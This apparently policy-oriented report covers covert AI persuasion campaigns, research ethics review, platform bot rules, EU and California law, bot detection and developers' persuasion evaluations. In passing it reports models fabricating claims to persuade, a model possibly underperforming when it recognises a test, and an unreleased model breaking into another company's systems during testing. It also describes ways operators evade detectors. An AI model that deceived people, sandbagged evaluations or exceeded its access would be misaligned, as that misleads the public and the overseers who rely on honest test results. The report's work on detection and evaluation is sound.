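Existing review criteria can also miss inferred personal traits. The Zurich checklist covers whether participants will have to reveal sensitive information, but the researchers used software to guess it from old posts instead of asking for it. The Common Rule's condition on private information might not cover these guesses either, because the posts were public. Yet someone who mentioned a church in one discussion and a pregnancy in another has not published a profile of themselves, and may be unhappy to find that a stranger has compiled one.

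An ethics committee could allow an invented name or photograph when the research question depends on it, and refuse invented experiences whose only purpose is to make an argument more convincing. The moderators and the Coalition both object to accounts that pretend to belong to a racial minority or to have survived a crime. But a total ban on invented identities would also rule out studies that test the effect of the identity itself. Munger needed accounts that looked white or Black to find out whose rebukes worked, and researchers who study discrimination send employers fictitious job applications for much the same reason.

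The Common Rule requires researchers to get a review board's approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger. This works when changes are rare, but a live persuasion test with a closed feedback loop may change its messages after every batch of responses, which is more often than any board can meet.

A committee could instead approve limits within which the messages may change. For a test of arguments about the road tax, it might allow any wording that relies on the council's published figures, and forbid personal stories and messages aimed at individuals. It could also ask the researchers to stop if a sample of new messages broke those limits. Models trained to win approval can drift towards fabrication, as the simulated trials at the Old Bailey showed, and a committee that reviewed only the opening messages would not see that happen.

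The largest gap in ethics review is that most people who could run such a test never have to submit it to an ethics committee. Colleagues could at least review a university researcher's plan to test covert messages about the road tax, but the supporter with thirty accounts or a company such as IntelEye could run the same test without telling anyone.

The Common Rule did not require Facebook to seek review of its 2012 experiment, and Cornell University decided that its review programme did not apply because Facebook had collected the data. The Coalition thinks companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI than academics are. It wants regulators and the industry to support public disclosure of digital experiments, whoever conducts them. Stricter university committees would have no effect on companies' experiments, and could even leave companies knowing more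 about AI persuasion than the public does.

### A checklist for reviewers

These questions draw on the proposals and rules above. A committee could put them to anyone who plans to test persuasive messages on people who haven't consented.

| Question | Basis | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Could a message expose anyone, including bystanders, to more than everyday risk? | Common Rule; Hurst in Horizons | The principle is widely accepted for participants. The university and its critics disagreed about how risky the Zurich study was. |
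| Could a study with consent answer the question, perhaps by hiding only who is doing the persuading? | Common Rule; Hurst | Yes. The Zurich researchers argued that consent makes behaviour unrealistic. |
| Is the study large and well designed enough to justify the intrusion? | Hurst's condition on expected knowledge | Not in principle. The university saw important insights in the Zurich results, and the moderators saw none. |
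| Have the people who run the community agreed? | Hurst; the moderators in AI Incident Database | Yes. Zurich's 2026 checklist lets researchers depart from local rules if they can justify it. |
| Will the accounts claim identities or experiences that are false? | The moderators; Coalition for Independent Technology Research | Yes. Some studies of prejudice depend on false identities. |
| Will software infer personal traits, and does the study need them? | The moderators | Yes. The posts are public, but their writers did not expect profiling. |
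| Which changes require a new review, and what limits apply to messages that adapt? | Common Rule; Zurich's 2025 guide | Yes. American boards must approve changes in advance, while Zurich's group applications allow many without review. |
| Who watches for harm during the study, and who can stop it? | Practice of Velez and colleagues, whose system sent instant alerts about unsafe conversations | Little, though a check before posting protects people better than an alert afterwards. |
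| How will each participant find out, and can they withdraw their data? | Hurst; Zurich's 2025 guide | The method is. The researchers who gave out Reddit awards chose a public post over individual messages. |
| Must the researchers resolve the committee's objections before they start? | The moderators' demand for stronger oversight | Yes. Zurich treated its committee's advice as non-binding. |
| May the researchers publish if they broke the conditions? | The moderators | Yes. The moderators wanted to remove the incentive to break rules, while the university thought suppression disproportionate. |

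## Platform rules and the law

A platform's rules apply to everyone with an account, including campaign firms, over which ethics committees have no authority. In Europe and California, laws on AI and bots apply too. Most of these rules target deception about who or what is speaking. None mentions using audience reactions to adjust messages, and none can be enforced unless someone finds the accounts.

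### What the platforms prohibit

The Zurich study broke r/changemyview's ban on undisclosed AI-generated comments. Reddit's chief legal officer said it also broke the company's user agreement and sitewide rules, as 404 Media reported.

Reddit has no sitewide ban on AI-written posts, but moderators can set stricter rules for their own forums, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Few had done so by 2024. *AI Rules?* (2024) found rules about AI in almost 19% of the largest 1% of forums that had any rules, and smaller forums were much less likely to have them. These rules were most common in forums about art and celebrities.

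In 2026 Reddit tightened its treatment of automated accounts. Permitted automated accounts carry an "App" label, which began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Accounts that behave like bots may have to show that a person is behind them, using a passkey or Apple's Face ID. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, says that these checks will be rare and that the company has no current plans to act against AI-written text posted by real people.

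This still allows a mixed team of people and software to operate. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device and unlocked with the owner's face, fingerprint or code. It shows that someone is holding the phone, but not that they wrote the post or that they have only one account. Unless Reddit limits how many accounts a device can verify, the supporter of the road tax could pass the check thirty times on the same phone.

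Meta's main policy applies to how accounts behave rather than what they post. Meta defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. Meta can therefore remove thirty fake accounts posing as neighbours even if they quote the council's repair costs accurately, while this policy doesn't cover real neighbours who post a wrong figure under their own names, although other rules might.

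Meta removes each network of accounts as a whole, which is the right approach to live persuasion testing. An operator who loses three accounts out of thirty still has the test results and can use the other 27 to post the winning message. But Meta has to establish that the accounts belong together, and it often relies on technical evidence that outsiders can't see, which makes its decisions hard for them to check.

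X allows automated accounts, asks their operators to label them, and requires prior approval for AI-powered reply bots. It also bans using several accounts to manipulate a conversation. TikTok bans covert influence operations and requires creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The labelling rule doesn't cover written comments, but a covert persuasion test there would still break TikTok's rules on deceptive accounts.

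All these platforms therefore prohibit a network of fake accounts posing as neighbours, but hardly any of their rules stop a person from posting under their own name, checking the likes each evening and asking a model for more posts like the ones that did best.

### How many accounts the platforms catch

Reddit's automated filters reportedly hid 21 of the 34 accounts in the Zurich study. The researchers said that users never voiced any suspicion of AI. Both reports can be true, because readers see mainly the comment, while Reddit can also see how an account behaves. According to Slashdot, one signal Reddit uses is how quickly an account tries to write or post. That would have been a weak clue here, since the accounts together posted only 10 to 15 comments a day.

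A 62% catch rate wouldn't stop a determined operator. The operator would need about 78 accounts to keep 30 working, and phone verification for all of them would cost about $8 at the average British price.

The filters could still spoil the operator's test. Platforms sometimes hide an account's posts without telling its owner, who sees no replies and may blame the message. Suppose ten accounts post the argument about rising costs, which gets a supportive reply from 6% of readers, and ten post the pothole argument, which gets one from 3%. The filters hide eight accounts in the first group and two in the second, and each remaining account reaches 100 readers. The operator counts 12 supportive replies for rising costs and 24 for potholes, and drops the rising costs argument even though it works twice as well. A careful operator would notice the hidden posts by looking for them while logged out.

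Nobody knows how many covert accounts get past the filters. According to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media...* (2026), a company that studied the 2026 race for governor of Georgia estimated that, at times, as many as one in four replies on X came from inauthentic accounts. The company found that such accounts targeted both candidates, and it saw signs of coordination among hundreds of them.

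The one-in-four figure describes the worst periods and depends on the company's own classification. If its method caught 80% of inauthentic replies but also flagged 20% of genuine ones, it would flag one in four replies when only about 8% were inauthentic.

Detection mistakes matter even more when covert accounts are rare. If 200 of 10,000 accounts discussing the road tax are automated, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 160 automated accounts and 490 real people. If the platform bans every flagged account, about three-quarters of the banned accounts will belong to real people.

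### Combining weak clues

It is hard to tell from a single post whether AI wrote it, especially if the operator has trained the model on human writing. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that the strongest detector easily caught posts from unmodified models given only a topic. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of human posts, the detector did worst against a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on relatively little data.

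The Zurich researchers' community-aligned model was also a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and it earned fewer deltas than the generic models. If the fine-tuning caused this, which is uncertain, operators may have to give up some persuasiveness for a better disguise.

An alternative is to look for campaigns instead of individual posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted messages written by a GPT model among real social media posts, so it was known which posts a detector should flag. The best detector tested was based on RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text. Grimme then combined its results across time periods, users and topics. A dozen suspicious posts about the same new topic in one hour are stronger evidence of a campaign than any one of them alone.

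The method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 American presidential election, it detected signs of coordination and increasing amounts of AI-generated content.

Combining a detector's results across several posts from the same account makes them more reliable. Suppose a detector catches only 40% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If a platform checks 20 posts from each account and acts only when the detector flags at least four, it will catch about 98% of accounts that post only AI-written text and wrongly accuse about one person in 23,000.

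This assumes the detector's mistakes are independent, which they usually aren't. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their English before every post may trigger the detector repeatedly.

The planted campaigns can't show how well the method would find an operator who used a different model or fine-tuned one to avoid detection. The election data can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because it has no correct labels to check the results against. Even if the method correctly finds that posts are AI-written and coordinated, that doesn't prove deception, because a campaign's real volunteers may all use the same app to write their posts.

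Published accuracy figures for bot detectors also tend to be too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes this to the common practice of comparing bots with randomly chosen users. A pensioner who posts about road tax fifty times a day is much harder to distinguish from a bot than someone who posts once a week. The paper recommends including such active but uncoordinated users in the comparison, and testing detectors on a later election or a different platform than those in their training data.

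A detector may also make more mistakes about one side of a debate than the other. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of discussion on the messaging service Telegram during a crisis, tests for this by setting each detector to find 80% of the planted campaign channels, then measuring how many ordinary channels from each political perspective it wrongly flags. If a detector flagged 2% of the road tax's genuine supporters and 10% of its genuine opponents, a platform that acted on the results would itself tilt the debate toward the supporters.

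Live persuasion testing might be detectable because the accounts drop the losing arguments after each round and switch to the winner. A platform could look for groups of accounts that change arguments together. Real campaigners also copy successful arguments, so this pattern would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the accounts were running tests.

### A referendum network under European law

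Suppose a firm in an EU country runs 300 automated accounts before a national referendum on a road tax. The accounts pose as commuters, nurses and shopkeepers on Facebook and X, and none discloses that it is automated. Software writes the posts, replies to voters, counts the responses and drops the arguments that do badly.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. It applies only if several conditions hold:

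- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The firm's network is plainly deceptive because its software poses as nurses. Material distortion is harder to establish. The firm's records of which arguments it tested and kept would help to show its objective, but its lawyers could reply that accurate arguments about repair costs inform voters, whoever posts them. It would also be hard to show that the posts changed anyone's decision. In the American chatbot experiment, which had a control group, eight weeks of hidden persuasion had an effect barely distinguishable from zero.

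The need to show significant harm is probably the biggest obstacle to applying Article 5. The Act's introductory text refers in particular to harm to people's physical and psychological health and financial interests. If an account posing as a nurse persuades a voter to support a small road tax, the voter has been wronged, but not obviously harmed in any of these ways. The case would be stronger if the accounts frightened vulnerable people or tricked them out of money. Article 5 therefore seems poorly suited to dealing with ordinary covert campaigning, although courts may read "harm" more broadly in future.

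Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure whether or not the AI system causes harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A firm that builds a network of automated accounts for its own use would probably count as a provider, even if it started from someone else's open model. If so, its automated replies to voters would break the rule unless people were told they came from AI. It is less clear whether a post that people only read counts as a direct interaction.

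Another part of Article 50 covers those posts. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The firm could have an employee skim each batch, but it would struggle to claim editorial responsibility for posts it attributes to invented nurses.

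Companies that provide AI generators must also mark their output so that software can recognise it. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give generators on the market before August until 2 December to comply. It is hard to make marks in short texts survive rewording, and someone running an open model can often turn them off. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for Article 5.

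The Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms, not on the firm. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and X, must assess risks to elections and public debate every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law specifically mentions fake and automated use of a service. It doesn't require a platform to catch every covert account, so the firm's success wouldn't by itself show that Facebook had broken the law. These duties don't apply to a town's own message board.

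Since October 2025, EU rules on political advertising have required paid political messages, including those about referendums, to carry a label and identify their sponsor. If a campaign is paying the firm and the posts lack this information, the simplest legal case may have little to do with AI. An investigator with the contract and the posts wouldn't need to prove that a model wrote the posts or that they changed anyone's vote.

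### The same network in California

Suppose a firm runs a network of automated accounts before a vote on a California ballot measure. The state's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. The firm can comply by disclosing clearly and conspicuously that each account is a bot.

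The law has two large gaps. First, it defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so a firm whose employee approves each post can argue that the account isn't a bot. Second, the operator must intend to deceive people about the content of the message. An invented story from a fake nurse meets that requirement more clearly than an accurate figure does.

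The table shows how small changes to the network would affect its position.

| Rule | Software posts unaided | A person approves every post | Every account has a clear AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Breaks it | Breaks it | Probably complies |
| Reddit's rules on automation | Breaks them without an "App" label | Unclear, since Reddit allows people to post AI-written text | Complies if registered, subject to each forum's rules |
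| AI Act, Article 5 | Applies only with distortion and significant harm | Same | Same, but deception is harder to show |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Breaks it | Unclear | Complies |
| California's bot law | Breaks it if the operator intends to deceive people about the content | Probably doesn't apply | Complies |

Both disclosure laws are weakest against teams that combine people and AI, which Schroeder and colleagues expect to become common before autonomous swarms do. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring disclosure whenever AI wrote the message and the account's identity is false, regardless of how much a person helped.

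### Labels, anonymity and privacy

Anonymous political argument has a long and respectable history. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, but in 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. A rule that exposed every anonymous account would silence people like McIntyre as well as automated accounts posing as neighbours.

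A bot label can disclose that an account is automated without naming its owner. The conflict with anonymity begins when a platform has to check accounts whose owners say they are human. Reddit wants to confirm that a person is present without learning who it is. Engadget reports that the company is also considering World ID, a system that scans people's irises to give each person only one credential. That would make it harder for one person to pose as thirty different people, although people could sell or lend their verified accounts.

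Checking official documents raises an operator's costs but doesn't stop the trade in verifications. Japan's photo identification rule helps make phone verifications about 19 times as expensive there as in the United States, but they are still on sale. The higher price might deter a hobbyist but not a firm with a paying client. Document checks would also give someone who discusses abuse or a loss of faith under a pseudonym good reason to fear a database linking that pseudonym to their passport.

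Checking only suspicious accounts seems a better compromise, provided the check is mild. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 490 real people. Asking them to unlock a phone would be a nuisance, but demanding their passports would be a serious intrusion.

Labeling a message as AI-generated may do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. Some participants read that an AI model had written the message, some read that human experts had, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no detectable difference to how much participants changed their minds. Participants in the conspiracy-theory experiments also knew they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them.

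These experiments tested one message or one conversation at a time. A covert network also makes it look as if many people agree, and labels should largely remove that effect. Readers who can see that thirty accounts supporting a road tax are all bots have no reason to take them as a sign of public support. Labels might also reduce reach if people scroll past labelled posts, but an experiment that requires everyone to read the message can't measure this.

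### Whether the rules stop the wrong people

Strict rules are easier to enforce against honest researchers than against operators in other countries, who can abandon their accounts and buy more. A university team has an address, an employer and a reputation, and it eventually publishes what it did. Reddit could threaten the Zurich researchers with legal action because they had come forward.

Independent researchers already struggle to get data. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from a social media research centre at Indiana University, describes growing barriers to access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

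Although the rules burden researchers, they give platforms grounds to remove a network without deciding whether its arguments are true, and they give users a reason to trust that most accounts are what they seem. An exemption for anyone who claims to be doing research would be easy to abuse. IntelEye, the Israeli company that bought 10,000 accounts, also described its work as research.

Supervised access is better than a general exemption. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply through a national regulator for a large platform's internal data to study risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. This procedure took effect in October 2025.

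Public reports on influence operations usually don't show whether arguments that succeeded in one batch of posts became more common in the next. Researchers could check this if they had every post from a removed network, with its time and the responses it received. They would still need the AI company's records to see whether the operator had told the model to use those results.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers access to data, not permission to experiment on users. The closest precedent for experiments is a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election, in which consenting users saw altered feeds on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, posts appeared in chronological order for three months, with no detectable effect on political polarisation. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, used the phrase "independence by permission"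 to describe the arrangement, in which the academics had the final say over the papers but Meta's employees handled the raw data.

A supervised persuasion test could follow the same model with more independence. Members of a forum would agree to receive AI-written replies at unannounced times over several months. The platform would know which accounts belonged to the study, and an outside body would log every message and be able to stop the test. The software could revise its replies after each round for half of the participants and never revise them for the other half. A survey of all participants, including those who deleted their posts, would then measure how much the revisions added to persuasion.

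The same study could test the platform's defences. If the team that runs the filters didn't know which accounts were in the study, the researchers could measure how many the filters caught and how quickly. They could publish those results, and how much trial and error improved persuasion, if at all, without releasing the most persuasive messages.

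## What capability evaluations should measure

An AI developer can test a model before anyone uses it to write posts for automated accounts, whereas a platform can catch those accounts only once they exist. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do if misused, so that the developer can add safeguards or withhold the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published persuasion tests that measured how well a model argues in one message or one conversation, but not whether it argues better after seeing how people respond.

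### OpenAI's test on old forum posts

OpenAI also used r/changemyview to measure persuasion, but it posted nothing there. It collected old posts from the forum and persuasive human replies to them, then asked a model to reply to the same posts. Human raters scored a random selection of the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones a model had written. The model's score, which OpenAI called a percentile, was the probability that a random reply from the model would be rated higher than a random human reply.

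In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. It treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores are now only of historical interest.

The Zurich researchers also reported percentiles, but these aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The Zurich team ranked delta rates against those of regular commenters. OpenAI compared single replies, and its raters were bystanders who may never have held the opinion in the post. They judged how persuasive a reply looked, which often doesn't predict how much it changes people's minds. The models may also have seen the old posts and their winning replies during training.

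A percentile also has a ceiling, so a model that already wins 90% of its comparisons can gain only ten more points, however much more persuasive it becomes. The test is still a reasonable first check because it deceives nobody and a developer can repeat it cheaply for every new model.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model reached the most dangerous level for persuasion if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

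OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. To be listed, a risk must now meet five criteria: it could plausibly lead to harm, testers can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. To address persuasion, the company instead bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports laws about labelling the origin of content.

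OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, and it commits to developing better tests for them. Persuasion isn't on that list either. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI. When thezvi asked OpenAI's own o3 model about the decision, the response included a recommendation to make persuasion at least a research category. A chatbot's answer about its developer's policy is weak evidence, but the recommendation is sensible because research is the usual response to a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

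OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it decided to do so because its Astra model appeared to be reaching the critical level for cyber capability and an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing. Neither event involved persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still judging Astra under the existing framework on 1 September 2026.

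Google moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for such a model, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

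The threshold covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Arguing with a covert account in a thread would presumably count as an interaction. It is less clear whether a post counts if thousands of people read it without replying.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Its description of that risk mentions influence over several turns of conversation and people who can't tell they are being influenced, which is closer to live trial-and-error persuasion than Google's threshold is. By signing the code, OpenAI promised to assess manipulation for the European market, although its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

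Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying the risk was real but not yet well enough understood. Earlier that year, it had tested how persuasive its Claude models were with single written arguments, and versions allowed to make things up were the most persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributes mainly by measuring persuasion, and its staff helped run the large British experiments on persuasive conversations.

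### How Google DeepMind tests manipulation

Google DeepMind researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation gets around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

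Nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated an opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards that also favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. It was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in the other. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and chose whether to commit to an action or spend money on it. Everyone then watched a debriefing video and had to take a quiz on it.

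Models that used manipulative tactics more often were not reliably more successful, so a developer can't estimate the danger by counting those tactics in transcripts, although this would be much cheaper than recruiting people. Results also differed between countries and subjects. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health, and that success in one domain didn't predict success in another. A developer therefore has to test the specific subject and country of interest, such as political persuasion in India.

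Akbulut and colleagues point out that the efficacy figure counts everyone who moved, even people who moved because they heard a good argument. The researchers limited themselves to mild harms because they could not ethically cause severe ones, so any conclusion about severe harm is an extrapolation.

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a smaller study of 610 people in Britain to see whether the model had reached the threshold. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models changed opinions and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but the study found no significant difference between the two models.

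That last result is weaker than it sounds. The study compared 421 people who talked to a model with 189 who read the cards. Assuming individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, even 421 people per model would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models only if the true difference was at least about 3.9 points. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, an improvement that a study of this size could easily miss.

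### What one conversation leaves out

In these tests, the researchers find the reader, hold the reader's attention and measure the result, all of which an operator of covert accounts has to do. Olejnik and colleagues argue that nobody can recognise a campaign from isolated messages, because the evidence lies in how accounts coordinate and adapt over time. The same problem arises in predicting from isolated messages how well a model could run a campaign.

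| Ability | Why a single message can't show it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an audience | The researchers supply the readers | People reached per account and per dollar |
| Holding a persona | The text is too short to contradict itself | Contradictions over several weeks, and how often readers identify the account as automated |
| Reading responses | Nobody answers | How well the model predicts from people's replies whose opinion changed |
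| Improving | There is only one round | The gain after each round, measured on new readers |
| Keeping costs down | The researchers pay for attention | Total spending per person moved |

Researchers could use existing conversations to test how well a model reads responses. They could take conversations from a study whose participants had consented, ask the model to rank the participants by how much their opinions changed, and compare the ranking with the participants' survey answers. A model that can't do this would have trouble learning from a thread of replies, and would probably end up writing for whoever replies most often.

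Cost per person moved is the most useful of these figures because it combines the others. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation with people they recruited through advertisements. If those conversations had worked as well as the ones in the tuition experiment, which raised support by 13 percentage points, each new supporter would have cost about $28. Five weeks later the gain had fallen to 5 points, so each remaining supporter would have cost about $74. A model that was twice as persuasive would halve these costs, and so would one that found readers at half the price, but a test of single messages would measure only the first improvement.

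### A test over several rounds

A developer could measure improvement directly, with people who have agreed to take part. Suppose the subject is the road tax. Participants know that they will read persuasive material and that software may have written it, and they don't know which side it will take. The evaluation would run like this:

1. The model writes 20 messages, and 10,000 participants each read one of them and rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100.
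2. The model sees the results and any comments, and writes 20 new messages. Another 10,000 people read those. This happens until there have been five rounds.
3. New participants, who took no part in the earlier rounds, are divided at random into four groups. One reads the final winner, one reads the original 20 messages, one reads the product of a model that received scrambled results, and one reads something unrelated.
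4. Researchers ask the same people for their opinion again a month later.

The group that reads the original messages is the fixed-message control. Without it, a rise in support over five rounds could be due to worsening roads. Comparison with the group given unrelated reading shows how much the messages persuade.

A model that rewrites its messages five times may improve just by having more attempts, whatever the audience does. The scrambled results control for this. A second copy of the model also rewrites its messages after each round, but receives the scores in random order. If the two copies end up equally persuasive, the model gained nothing from the audience. This comparison needs no extra participants until the last step, because the second copy can use the first copy's scores.

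New participants are needed because of the winner's curse and because people who have read several rounds of arguments about the tax are no longer a normal audience.

By the selection formula, the model would gain about 1.2 points in the first round and 0.4 in each later one, so after five rounds the winning message would be about 2.8 points better than an average original. This assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of one point among the original messages and half a point among the rewrites, that rewrites are on average as good as the message they came from, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting the 2.8-point difference would take about 1,250 people per group.

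The delayed survey needs far more people. If only 40% of the advantage survives the month, as with the conversations in Britain, the difference shrinks to 1.1 points and the researchers need about 7,800 people per group. Feedback collected within minutes may favour messages whose effects fade within days, and researchers who skip the delayed survey because of its size would not detect this.

The whole study would need about 81,000 people, slightly more than the British experiments. At $2.50 per response it would cost around $280,000, before allowing for dropouts. That is a lot for an academic department but very little for a company that trains frontier models. If the messages differed as little as the 2020 presidential advertisements did, five rounds would gain only about 0.3 points, which the test would probably not detect. Finding no gain would still be useful, because it would make an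 immediate gain of much more than a point unlikely.

Truthfulness is the hardest part to handle. The researchers need to know whether the model becomes less honest as it improves, as the simulated prosecutors did, but they shouldn't leave participants believing false things about the road budget. Correcting the errors straight away would spoil the survey a month later. The researchers could instead have fact-checkers read every message before any participant does, which is feasible with 20 messages a round, and replace those that contain false claims. The number of replacements in each round would then show whether the model is drifting towards fabrication. However, the test would understate what an operator willing to lie could achieve. The size of the gap is uncertain, because fabrication helped in Anthropic's 2024 test and made no difference in the British one.

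Giving a team of human writers the same results after each round would also be useful, though their messages would need another 50,000 readers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define dangerous capabilities by what a model adds to existing tools, and a test without human writers can't measure that.

None of this covers finding an audience or keeping up a persona. To test those skills, researchers could modify the supervised forum test described earlier, placing volunteers in small discussion groups for eight weeks. Automated members would adapt to responses in some groups and post fixed messages in others, and the remaining groups would have no automated members. The researchers should assign whole groups at random and survey every volunteer, including those who never open a thread. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study how agentic capabilities affect manipulation, and a test like this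 would be a good start.

### Whether persuasion is a severe model risk

The argument for treating persuasion like cyberattacks or biological weapons is mostly about scale and timing. A small shift in opinion could decide a close national vote, and some votes plausibly have economic effects in the hundreds of billions. The result may also be impossible to remedy, which is one of OpenAI's criteria, because nobody reruns a referendum when investigators expose a network a month later.

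The counterargument is that persuasive models have so far lacked an audience. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. OpenAI says the Russian network behind the International Burke Institute appears to have reached only small audiences, so a more persuasive model would have done little for it.

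On present evidence the second argument is stronger. Stopping the development of a model because it writes convincing posts about taxes would be hard to justify when covert campaigns struggle to get such posts read. But the argument depends on distribution being separate from the model's abilities, and that may not last. Because views are easy to count, an agent could learn by trial and error which threads are growing, which accounts get followed and when to reply. If automated members of the discussion groups reached more people each week without paid promotion, there would be good reason to take the risk more seriously. Developers should therefore keep testing persuasion, as a research category or under an exploratory threshold, even if they don't yet treat it as a severe risk.

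### Refusals and open models

A model's ability to persuade people is separate from its willingness to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested willingness on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any tricks to get around its safeguards. Google DeepMind had found that the same model was below the company's manipulation threshold, and both findings can be true.

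A developer has to remove a model's refusals before measuring its capability. OpenAI does this for the risks it still tracks by testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, with the best available tools. A model might also recognise a test and underperform. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) has a section on this problem for several risks, including chemical and biological ones. In a persuasion test, researchers could check for it by also presenting the task as routine advertising work and comparing the results.

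Refusals are a weak defence against live persuasion testing. A request for ten versions of a paragraph about potholes is harmless in itself, and a model that refused it would fail honest campaigners who ask for the same thing. The harm comes from posting the paragraphs under the names of thirty invented neighbours. A developer has a better chance than a model judging a single request of spotting the whole pattern, such as a customer who repeatedly pastes in engagement counts from dozens of personas and asks for more of whatever worked.

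A developer can see how its model is used only while the model runs on its own servers. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it out of the developer's sight, as the groups in the New York Times investigation did. They can also train it further, or add a reward model to pick its replies, as the British researchers did, and a test of the model as released would miss the gain. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company in Fortune (2025) for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests matter more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw it later.

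Open models also weaken the case for restricting closed ones. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, because releasing its own would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment only if its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

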